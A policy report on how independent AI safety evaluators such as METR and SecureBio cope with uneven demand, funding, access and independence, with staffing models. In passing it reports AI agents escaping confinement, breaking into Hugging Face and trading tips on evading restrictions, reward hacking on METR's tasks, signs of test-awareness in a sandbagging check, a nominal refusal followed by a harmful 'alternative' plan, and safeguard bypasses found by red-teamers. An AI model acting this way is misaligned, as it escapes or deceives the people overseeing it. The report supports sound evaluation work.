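# Keeping independent AI safety evaluators available when developers' demand for them rises and falls

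## Who evaluates AI models from outside, and where demand for the work comes from

Independent AI safety evaluators are outside organisations that test advanced AI models and check how safely the models' developers operate. Developers are the companies that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developer usually decides whether an outside test takes place, when it starts and how much the testers may see. Commissions therefore cluster around new model releases and after accidents, but evaluators have to pay for salaries, secure computers and specialist training all year.

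An evaluator with only enough staff for quiet months cannot meet demand in busy ones. It can keep reserve capacity, meaning more staff and equipment than ordinary demand requires, but someone has to pay for it when utilisation (the share of working time spent on commissioned evaluations) is low. If the developer pays, the evaluator may find it harder to publish unfavourable findings.

### What evaluators do

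An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Tests for dangerous abilities came first. In March 2024 TIME described how Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian nonprofit, tested whether a model could copy itself to other computers and earn the money to keep running. Its researchers searched for the prompts that drew out the model's best performance, gave it tools, and trained it further on component tasks such as searching through large numbers of files. If the model still made no progress, they could be fairly confident that it would also fail in the real world, even if it were slightly stronger. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, expected that confidence to shrink as models improved. A model that nearly succeeds needs longer and harder tests, so the labour per model is likely to grow.

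Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents running inside the company. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacks revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

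Evaluators also check what developers claim. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, they can re-run the developer's own tests, trace the argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe, or ask whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz on pathogens, for example, may measure textbook biology but reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. An audit covers more than a single model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The paper ranks audits on four levels of assurance, the top two of which are not yet feasible, and places the best current practice on the lowest.

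A developer short of expertise or staff can also bring in outsiders during periods of intensive testing, which the Forum calls supplementation. This is convenient for the developer but awkward for the evaluator, because the work comes when the developer's workload peaks.

This work takes an unusual mix of skills. Testers need to understand how AI models work, the statistics of unreliable results, and the hazard itself, so testing for hacking takes a security specialist and testing for biological weapons takes a biologist. Checking a developer's safety argument takes experience with such structured arguments, and an audit also requires knowledge of corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators subcontract or form consortia when one organisation lacks the full range of skills. The methods are also unsettled. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the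 loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure that results reveal much beyond the test settings.

Outside evaluators differ in access as much as in skill. Most have tested models remotely, sending prompts through an interface and reading the answers. Some receive a variant with the safeguards removed. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually on its premises, with nearly the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee. Charnock and colleagues argue that remote testing can't reveal much about risks that depend on how a developer uses its own models, because those risks arise in live systems that remote testers never see.

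### Who does the work and who funds it

Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. CNBC (2026) counts METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among the small specialist groups, most of which are nonprofits. SecureBio, another nonprofit, concentrates on biology. The field also includes startups such as Vals AI, large consultancies such as Accenture, university researchers, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

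*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examined 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models and that often describe test results. It traced every evaluation cited in them to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations it mapped. Other organisations ran the remaining evaluations, about 166 in total, or a little over two per system card.

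The same outside evaluators test models for several developers, and some take money from a developer whose models they help test. The rest of their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated at random. If one large funder changed its priorities, several evaluators could lose funding at once, which could disrupt the testing of several developers' models.

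The map covers only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose, so it omits tests that developers left out of their system cards and grants that nobody announced. Counting evaluations also gives a short probe the same weight as a long investigation, so the outside share of evaluations, 32%, is a poor estimate of the outside share of effort.

### What sets off a commission

Model releases routinely create demand for outside evaluation. Evaluators need something close to the finished model, which exists only shortly before launch. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects the time pressure to get worse.

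Developers have also promised outside testing in their published safety frameworks, though in loose terms. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both provide for external evaluations "as appropriate". OpenAI commits to working with third parties "when available and feasible", but only if it first judges that a release warrants deeper testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI a score of 25% for its provisions on replication by third parties, partly because they left so much to the leadership's discretion. Because OpenAI's commitment depends on availability, it no longer applies if no qualified evaluator is free in the week before launch. A thinly staffed field can therefore lose commissions that might have paid for more staff.

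Incidents create work that nobody can schedule, and investigations have to begin while logs and memories are fresh. Political pressure often follows an incident and can lead developers to act before any law requires them to.

Law has the best chance of making developers' demand for outside evaluation regular. Signatories to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, and an Illinois act, SB 315, requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. Developers have also asked for such rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, for example, proposes a duty to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

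Customers and insurers could be an even steadier source of demand, since they need assurance all year, but this market is still mostly a plan. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into public procurement and to settle insurers' pending requests about whether policies may exclude AI risks. Those requests matter because an insurer that can exclude losses caused by AI has little reason to ask for an audit or pay for one.

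### Demand from 2023 to late 2026

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and founded the organisation that became METR, working alone at first. Early demand for outside evaluation was voluntary. On 21 July 2023 seven American companies made safety commitments to the White House, some of which called for third-party oversight. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that the commitments did not specify who would do the auditing. Eight more companies joined that September and also promised external testing before release, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). In October President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report on their largest models and share test results with the government. In November, at Bletchley in England, 29 countries declared that the makers of the most powerful systems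 were responsible for testing them.

The supply of outside evaluators fell far short of demand. By March 2024 METR had 20 employees, and TIME described it as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. Chris Painter, its policy director, said the tests were not ready.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set risk thresholds for their models and to consider outside evaluations where appropriate. On 1 July, Anthropic offered to pay other organisations to develop better tests. The French-language article *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks* quotes the company as writing that demand for good safety evaluations was exceeding supply. Anthropic was writing as a buyer, and its claim was as much about the supply of tests as about the supply of people to run them.

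Demand weakened in 2025. The American requirement that developers report to the government ended that year, according to Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. Such a cut reduces demand even if the number of tests stays the same, because each commission involves fewer hours of work, while the evaluator must keep the same specialists on hand. Officials in the new administration also distrusted the leading evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose supporters favour slower AI development, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Eastland also reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time,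 dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios described as a sharp change of approach in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By early August the White House also had a voluntary framework for vetting models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to show the details only to selected companies.

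In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their confinement during internal testing and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI in July and August to find out what the agents had done. Researchers later discovered an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits to swap tips on evading restrictions. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) recounts both events as background to Anthropic's decision to grant that access.

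On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that if developers are to promise to slow down, somebody has to be able to verify that they have, and he cites as a precedent the banking supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same kind of access, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced that Accenture would supply embedded evaluators.

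On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump had that day ordered the government to use in place of "AI". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team is to make sure the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" is then to assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board is to receive the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the pact deliberately light-touch. It has no legal force, although Trump told reporters it was "morally binding".

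It is unclear how much new work the accord will bring. Companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged more than this two weeks earlier. The more interesting change is that outsiders would assess internal controls, which run all year. These assessments need not wait for a release, which could in principle smooth demand. But the clause on outside assessment sets no frequency, so a company could satisfy it with occasional visits. The accord also leaves open who pays and how much the evaluator may see, much as the question of who would audit was left open in 2023.

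In October, CNBC wrote that evaluators had gone in two months from a sleepy corner of the industry to being asked to rescue it. By the middle of that month, METR had six people working inside Anthropic. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation require both audits and embedded evaluators. Until such legislation passes, most of the autumn's new demand depends on promises that the companies can narrow or withdraw.

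### Shortages of people, money and access

Calls to expand the field often treat three shortages as one: evaluators lack skilled people, money, and access to the models and systems they are supposed to examine. The OpenAI investigation shows why the distinction matters. METR said that it took no payment for the work, so the lack of a fee did not hold it back. The investigators lacked access, because they could not query the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, because the incident was so large, and this was at least partly a shortage of people. A bigger grant would not have fixed either shortage in six days.

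Skilled people are the slowest of the three to add. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. If each of the accord's six signatories took in a team the size of the one at Anthropic, the teams would need 36 people, most of METR's workforce, not counting anyone testing new releases. Other evaluators would share the work, but they recruit from the same pool. Requiring independence shrinks that pool further. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. An evaluator has few candidates left if it refuses to hire anyone with such ties, and has to manage conflicts of interest if it does hire them.

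Money can arrive much faster, and Freedman expects an influx, but its source can create a conflict of interest. In the simplest arrangement, the client-pays model, the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on 18 September asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR avoids the problem by relying on grants and refusing developers' money. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It says that in the long term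 the money should come from governments or from pooled funds, which would collect from several companies and pay evaluators through a separate administrator.

Only the developer can grant access to a model, and doing so costs it little money. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers engage outside assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to produce useful results, so the company being tested chooses both. Short notice is also an access problem, though from outside it can look like understaffing. If testers get ten days with a model, doubling their number still leaves them only ten days. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has drawn up a standard called AEF-1 on minimum conditions for independent work, but developers don't have to follow it.

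Publication is the most contested part of access. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has since begun to develop three tiers of access, and it decides which tier each evaluator is on. Evaluators on the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those on the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is on the third, which adds access close to an employee's but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

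Evaluators learn a good deal by talking to developers' staff, so their access depends on more than formal terms. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

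## SecureBio and OpenAI's Astra model: the cost of being ready for a release

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, SecureBio tested whether the model could help someone misuse biology. The two organisations had agreed on five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four business days (six calendar days), according to a disclosure that it published and NPR reported. The disclosure followed AEF-1, a standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

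A larger team could have done more in four days, but SecureBio could not have assembled one with the 10 to 14 days' notice that outside evaluators often get. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025 and could then run more large projects in parallel, but this growth took a year. An evaluator has to decide how many people to employ long before it knows when the next model will arrive.

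### What SecureBio can do in one week and in three

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. It ran four sets of biology questions, a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and two sets of multi-step tasks with biological software. Three staff biologists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours talking with the model. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards, and it remained uncertain whether they would hold.

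OpenAI turned off its content filters for the pre-release testing of GPT-5.6 Sol so that SecureBio could see what the model was capable of. It released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June, and SecureBio measured the safeguards only after that date, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

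OpenAI allowed more time in the autumn. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records access from 26 October and a final report on 13 November, 15 weekdays in all, ending four days before the public release. SecureBio found the main problem in the first week. In one of its tests, SecureBio asks an AI agent to get genetic sequences past the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order. With OpenAI's separate biology filters off, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release versions had refused all of them. Variants with the full public safeguards also refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

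SecureBio might well have found the same fault in the four days it had with the first Astra, but it would have had no time to check the repair.

### What AEF-1 covers

The AI Evaluator Forum's members, including SecureBio, wrote AEF-1, and several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. It consists largely of questions that an evaluator answers publicly about the conditions of a test and the evaluator's own conflicts of interest. SecureBio's published principles for its assessments give a good idea of what compliance involves.

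SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one users will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training, which shows what an attacker could gain by defeating the safeguards. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public report. The developer sees the report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but has no right to remove poor results. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

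SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of running an assessment and takes nothing from others. It discloses which arrangement applied in every public report, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. A fee that covers only the cost of running an assessment does not fund the evaluator in the months between assessments.

AEF-1 also relies on disclosure when access is short. The evaluator reports how long it had the model and how the lack of time probably affected its judgement. Readers of the Astra disclosure can therefore discount the findings, but OpenAI faced no penalty beyond some embarrassment for offering five days and giving four. The 20-day figure also comes from evaluators, who have an obvious interest in longer tests. SecureBio's autumn assessment found a serious fault and confirmed the fix in 15 days, so 20 is better treated as a rule of thumb than as the minimum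 for a useful test.

Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which argues that AEF-1's treatment of conflicts of interest makes compromised evaluators look independent. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it cannot deal with a developer's power over future access. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who is offered a job at four times his salary in the middle of a test. He worries that he will lose both the job and the next invitation if his report is lukewarm, so he writes a favourable one.

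The worry about invitations grows when an evaluator has less work, because an organisation paying idle staff depends more on its next commission. SecureBio's record is somewhat reassuring. Within weeks of SecureBio publishing its account of the shortened Astra test, OpenAI sent it another model and gave it nearly four times as long to examine it. But this is only one case, and a fault that a developer can fix before launch is among the easier findings to accept.

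### Staffing for the peak

A worked example gives an idea of what readiness costs. All its figures are illustrative; none comes from SecureBio's accounts.

Suppose an evaluator employs 12 people who each work 220 days a year, for a total of 2,640 person-days. It carries out 12 evaluations a year, each of which takes eight people 20 business days, or 160 person-days. The evaluations use 1,920 person-days a year, so utilisation is 73% and the evaluator has time to spare on paper.

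If three developers launch in the same month, three evaluations in one 20-day window would need 480 person-days. Twelve people can supply 240 if nobody is ill or on holiday. Even two evaluations at once would need 320, so the evaluator must turn work away or cut the scope of what it accepts.

Doubling the staff to 24 meets peak demand, but utilisation falls to 36% because the number of commissions stays the same. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, including salary, computing and secure premises, the annual cost rises from $4.8 million to $9.6 million, and the cost per evaluation from $400,000 to $800,000. If developers keep paying $400,000 per evaluation, someone else must cover the remaining $4.8 million each year.

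Whether that is worth paying depends on how often launches overlap. Suppose first that they fall independently and at random over a year of 250 working days. An average of 0.96 evaluations are then under way at any moment. The Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent random events coincide, gives the share of the year in which the evaluator has more work than its staff can handle.

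| Staff | Utilisation | Cost per evaluation | Share of the year overloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 73% | $400,000 | 25% |
| 16 | 55% | $533,000 | 7% |
| 24 | 36% | $800,000 | 2% |

The first four hires raise the cost per evaluation by a third and cut the overloaded share of the year from 25% to 7%. The next eight raise the cost by another half and cut the overloaded share by only five more percentage points. If launches were purely random, an evaluator would probably stop at about 16 people and accept an occasional overloaded month. If launches cluster, the overloaded share is higher, and the case for the last eight hires is stronger.

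Given 40 business days with the models instead of 20, the original 12 employees could finish all three evaluations, so the evaluator would not need to pay 12 more. This is by far the cheaper way for the evaluator and its funders to cover a peak in demand, but the developer would launch a month later, perhaps behind a rival. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators' work is so rushed because the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to set how extensive evaluations must be.

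Adding staff also works badly when the window is very short. An evaluator would need 40 people to fit 160 person-days of work into Astra's four business days. Even 40 people might not finish in time, because some steps have to wait for others. For example, SecureBio could not retest GPT-6.2 Astra until OpenAI had updated it.

### Sharing staff among several developers

An evaluator that serves several developers can work on one developer's launch while another needs little testing. The less their launches overlap, the less reserve capacity the evaluator needs.

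Take n developers whose demand for evaluation varies by the same amount. Call the standard deviation of each one's demand, the usual measure of spread around an average, σ. Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them: 0 if their demand is unrelated, 1 if it always rises and falls together. To find the spread of the total, add up the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) and the overlaps. Each developer contributes σ². Each of the n(n−1) pairings, counting A with B and B with A separately, contributes ρσ². The standard deviation of total demand is the square root of the sum:

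σ√(n + n(n−1)ρ)

For four developers, this is 2σ when ρ is 0, about 3.2σ when ρ is 0.5, and 4σ when ρ is 1. Average demand is four times a single developer's in every case, so sharing can reduce the reserve but not ordinary staffing.

In staff terms, suppose σ is 80 person-days in a 20-day window and an evaluator wants a reserve of two standard deviations. That is 160 person-days, or eight people. Four separate evaluators, each serving one developer, would keep 32 people in reserve between them. One shared evaluator would need 16 if launches were unrelated, 25 at a correlation of 0.5, and all 32 if launches always coincided. Clustering therefore eats up the saving. (The formula measures spread, and launches come in lumps, so these head counts are a guide and not a guarantee against overload.)

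There are good reasons to expect demand to cluster. A developer has an incentive to respond quickly when a rival launches a model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). One pair of dates is not enough to estimate ρ, but a shared team helps least when releases fall this close together. Political pressure also reaches all the developers at once, as it did when six companies signed the White House accord on the same day.

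The correlation could in principle be negative. Suppose four developers took turns, so that a launch by one made launches by the others less likely in the same month. If ρ were −1/3, total demand would not vary and the evaluator would need no reserve. But the developers would have to agree on test dates while competing with each other, and one that tested before its turn would gain from it.

The formula also assumes that any employee can do any of the work. Specialists can't stand in for one another, so an evaluator with 16 people in reserve may still have only one who can judge a particular result. Embedding evaluators inside developers also divides the pool. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), a letter published in September, calls for every developer to take in several organisations, each with deep expertise in a different risk. Those teams would have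 steadier work than release testers do, but someone embedded at Anthropic in September would not have been free to help with Astra.

### Whether to keep a specialist through a gap

An evaluator with too little work for the moment can let a specialist go and hope to rehire them later. It should keep them if

cT < p(R + L)

Here c is the monthly cost of employing the specialist and T is the length of the gap in months, so the evaluator saves cT by letting them go. The possible loss depends on p, the chance that the evaluator can't rehire them; R, the cost of finding and training a replacement; and L, the value of the work lost in the meantime.

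Suppose an evaluator has no work for a virologist for four months. Keeping the virologist on at $33,000 a month would cost $132,000. Letting them go might carry an even chance of losing them for good, because developers and universities want the same people. The evaluator would then spend $150,000 to recruit, vet and train a replacement, and would miss one evaluation worth $400,000 in the meantime. The expected loss from letting them go is half of $550,000, or $275,000. With these illustrative numbers, the evaluator should keep the virologist through any gap shorter than about eight months.

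If the virologist can earn half their cost from other work during the gap, c falls by half and the limit doubles to more than 16 months. SecureBio has such work through a consortium, led by the nonprofit FAR.AI, that won a European Commission contract to monitor whether AI widens access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Over three years, SecureBio is to supply ready-made biological evaluations, develop new ones, check their quality and measure how human experts perform on them. This work can occupy a biologist between launches, and much of it also prepares for the next launch. It helps when demand peaks only if the Commission's deadlines can move when a developer's model arrives.

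The length of the gap is the hardest of these quantities to predict. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI called off the launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests. An evaluator that had kept a virologist for an October launch would have faced a longer wait than planned. Money already spent on waiting should not affect the next decision, so the evaluator would apply the rule again, counting only the remaining months. If the launch were postponed repeatedly for short periods, the evaluator could reasonably decide to keep paying each time and end up spending more in total than it would have agreed to at the start.

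The answer also depends on whose valuation is used. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay a retainer for the same virologist, and it values the missed evaluation at $50,000, while the public would value it at $400,000. The expected loss from letting the virologist go drops to $100,000, less than the $132,000 cost of waiting, so the developer doesn't pay the retainer. It would pay for a gap of up to three months. For gaps of between three and eight months, it would let go a specialist whom the public would want to keep.

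A developer has several reasons to set L so low. If a dangerous ability slips through, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, while the company keeps the revenue from an early launch. Its own staff can run substitute tests, which may satisfy its managers even if they would satisfy no one else. An outside test can also delay the product, so a sales manager may prefer that it not happen.

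Part of the problem is that when a virologist is available to test four companies' models, each company counts only its own share of the benefit. If each would lose $50,000 of work, the four together would lose $200,000, and the expected loss would rise to $175,000. That is enough to justify the four-month wait, although none of the companies would pay for it alone. This is one argument for holding reserves in a common fund.

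L can be high. SecureBio's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra gave OpenAI the chance to repair a weak safeguard before launch, and a company that feared lawsuits or a public scandal would pay well for that. But such a finding is hard to price beforehand, because the developer decides on the retainer in the quiet months, before it knows whether there will be anything to find.

### How much AI agents can take over

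Renting computers suits irregular demand better than employing staff, because an evaluator can rent machines for a week and then stop paying. Much of SecureBio's testing is already automated. Its best-known test has 322 questions on practical virology, and SecureBio asks a model each one at least ten times. In some of its other tests, an AI model also grades the answers against a list of criteria.

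Agents can probably do a good deal more. In one test in SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an agent had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and it recovered 82% of their original performance on average. An agent that can do this can plausibly set up test environments, rerun the full set of tests on each new variant and sort the transcripts for human readers. A human team could not have retested after a fix within a four-day window, but retesting becomes much easier when most of the tests are automated.

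In the staffing example, suppose agents cut the human labour in each evaluation from 160 person-days to 80. Three simultaneous evaluations then need 240 person-days, which 12 people can supply in 20 days. The evaluator meets the peak without hiring anyone, for $4.8 million a year plus computing costs. However, its utilisation falls to 36%, just as it did when the staff doubled. A funder might ask why the organisation doesn't manage with six people. That would bring utilisation back to 73%, but six people could supply only 120 of the 240 person-days needed in the next crowded month. Automation makes reserve capacity cheaper, but the evaluator keeps that reserve only if it leaves the saved time unsold.

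Thorough tests also require a lot of computing, which costs money. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. An evaluator that limits computing to save money may therefore underestimate a model's abilities.

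Interpreting the results takes experts, as METR found with GPT-5.4. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. Based on its raw scores, GPT-5.4 could complete tasks of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring to get credit without doing the work. When METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours, according to OpenAI. Finding the error required examining how the model got its answers.

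Refusals can mislead in the same way. In a protein-design task, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run, but in many runs it then researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original, potentially dangerous request. An evaluator who only counted refusals would have recorded those runs as safe. It takes a biologist to judge whether the alternative would help someone who meant harm.

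A model's apparent honesty may need the same scrutiny. To see whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, Apollo Research told it, in effect, that high scores might lead its makers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly almost every time. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison samples. This is a reason to put less trust in the reassuring score.

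Agents can help with this reading, for example by flagging suspicious transcripts, and they will get better at it. For now, someone still has to check their work, as METR learned when its agents proved unreliable in the OpenAI investigation. If an evaluator uses a developer's own agents to examine that developer's newest model, the agents and the model may also share a blind spot.

Specialists also have to write new tests, which soon become too easy for the models. By April, GPT-5.5 had outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio added a version that is harder to solve by shortcuts. Attacking safeguards also still takes human skill, though people increasingly work with agents to do it. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its expert red team found a method that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request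 that OpenAI had supplied. The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool that applied the method automatically.

The number of specialists then limits an evaluator's capacity. Suppose four of the 12 employees are biologists, and each evaluation requires 60 person-days of their work that agents cannot do. Three simultaneous evaluations would require 180 person-days, but four biologists can supply only 80 in a 20-day window. Even if agents did everything else instantly, the team could finish only one evaluation and a third of the next. To serve all three developers, it would need either nine biologists or 45 business days of access to the models with the four it has.

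## METR: living on grants and refusing developers' money

Donors pay METR's salaries whether or not a developer is about to launch a model. METR doesn't charge developers for its assessments, so it loses no fees when demand falls or when it writes a harsh report. It still has to persuade donors to renew their gifts and developers to keep giving it access.

### From a team at ARC to $71 million in commitments

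METR began as ARC Evals, a team that Beth Barnes led inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave the team about $1.5 million in 2022, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and renamed itself METR that December.

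METR's first large grant came in October 2024. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

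The news nonprofit ProPublica publishes American charities' tax filings. Its page on METR, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists $13,603,035 in contributions and $8,234,524 in spending for 2024. The contributions are less than the Audacious award alone, so METR must have recorded some of the award in another year. METR ended 2024 with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending. It recorded no income from services, which fits its claim that developers don't pay it.

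In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. These are promises, which donors may pay in yearly instalments or only once METR meets certain conditions. Tax filings don't neatly separate promises from cash either, because under American accounting rules a charity generally records an unconditional promise as revenue straight away, even if the money will arrive over three years. It records a conditional promise only when it has met the conditions. The $13.6 million for 2024 may therefore include money that METR had yet to receive.

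Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles the $71 million to get "annualized" commitments of $142 million. That figure would be right only if METR raised another $71 million in the following six months, and donors who have just made large commitments seldom repeat them so soon.

METR has fewer than 50 staff. If it had 50, and each cost $600,000 a year including taxes, computing and premises (an illustrative figure, but plausible given the salaries METR now advertises), it would spend $30 million a year. The $71 million in commitments would then last about 28 months if donors paid in full, or about 14 months with 100 staff. At METR's 2024 rate of spending, the same sum would have lasted more than eight years.

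### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also can't take donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to *Why donate?* The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through funds that a charity legally owns but distributes on the donor's advice.

METR's rule used to be looser. In an earlier appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it would accept gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and these gifts made up less than half of its funding. It listed this among its conflicting incentives.

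The stricter rule is expensive because many of the developers' employees are rich and worried about AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates could come to $37.8 billion. METR can't accept a gift from any of them while they work at Anthropic.

METR's donors include the UK AI Security Institute, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled philanthropic funds, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. The published list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on its largest donor. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

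METR does accept free use of developers' models, in what it calls significant amounts, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes this access as given in exchange for help with testing, which makes it sound more like barter.

In *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile blog post about one of METR's job adverts, Ottenheimer (2026) values the credits that OpenAI donated for the Hugging Face investigation at roughly $400,000. That would have been about 5% of METR's spending in 2024. It is now less than the salary of one well-paid specialist, so METR could probably afford to pay for the credits itself.

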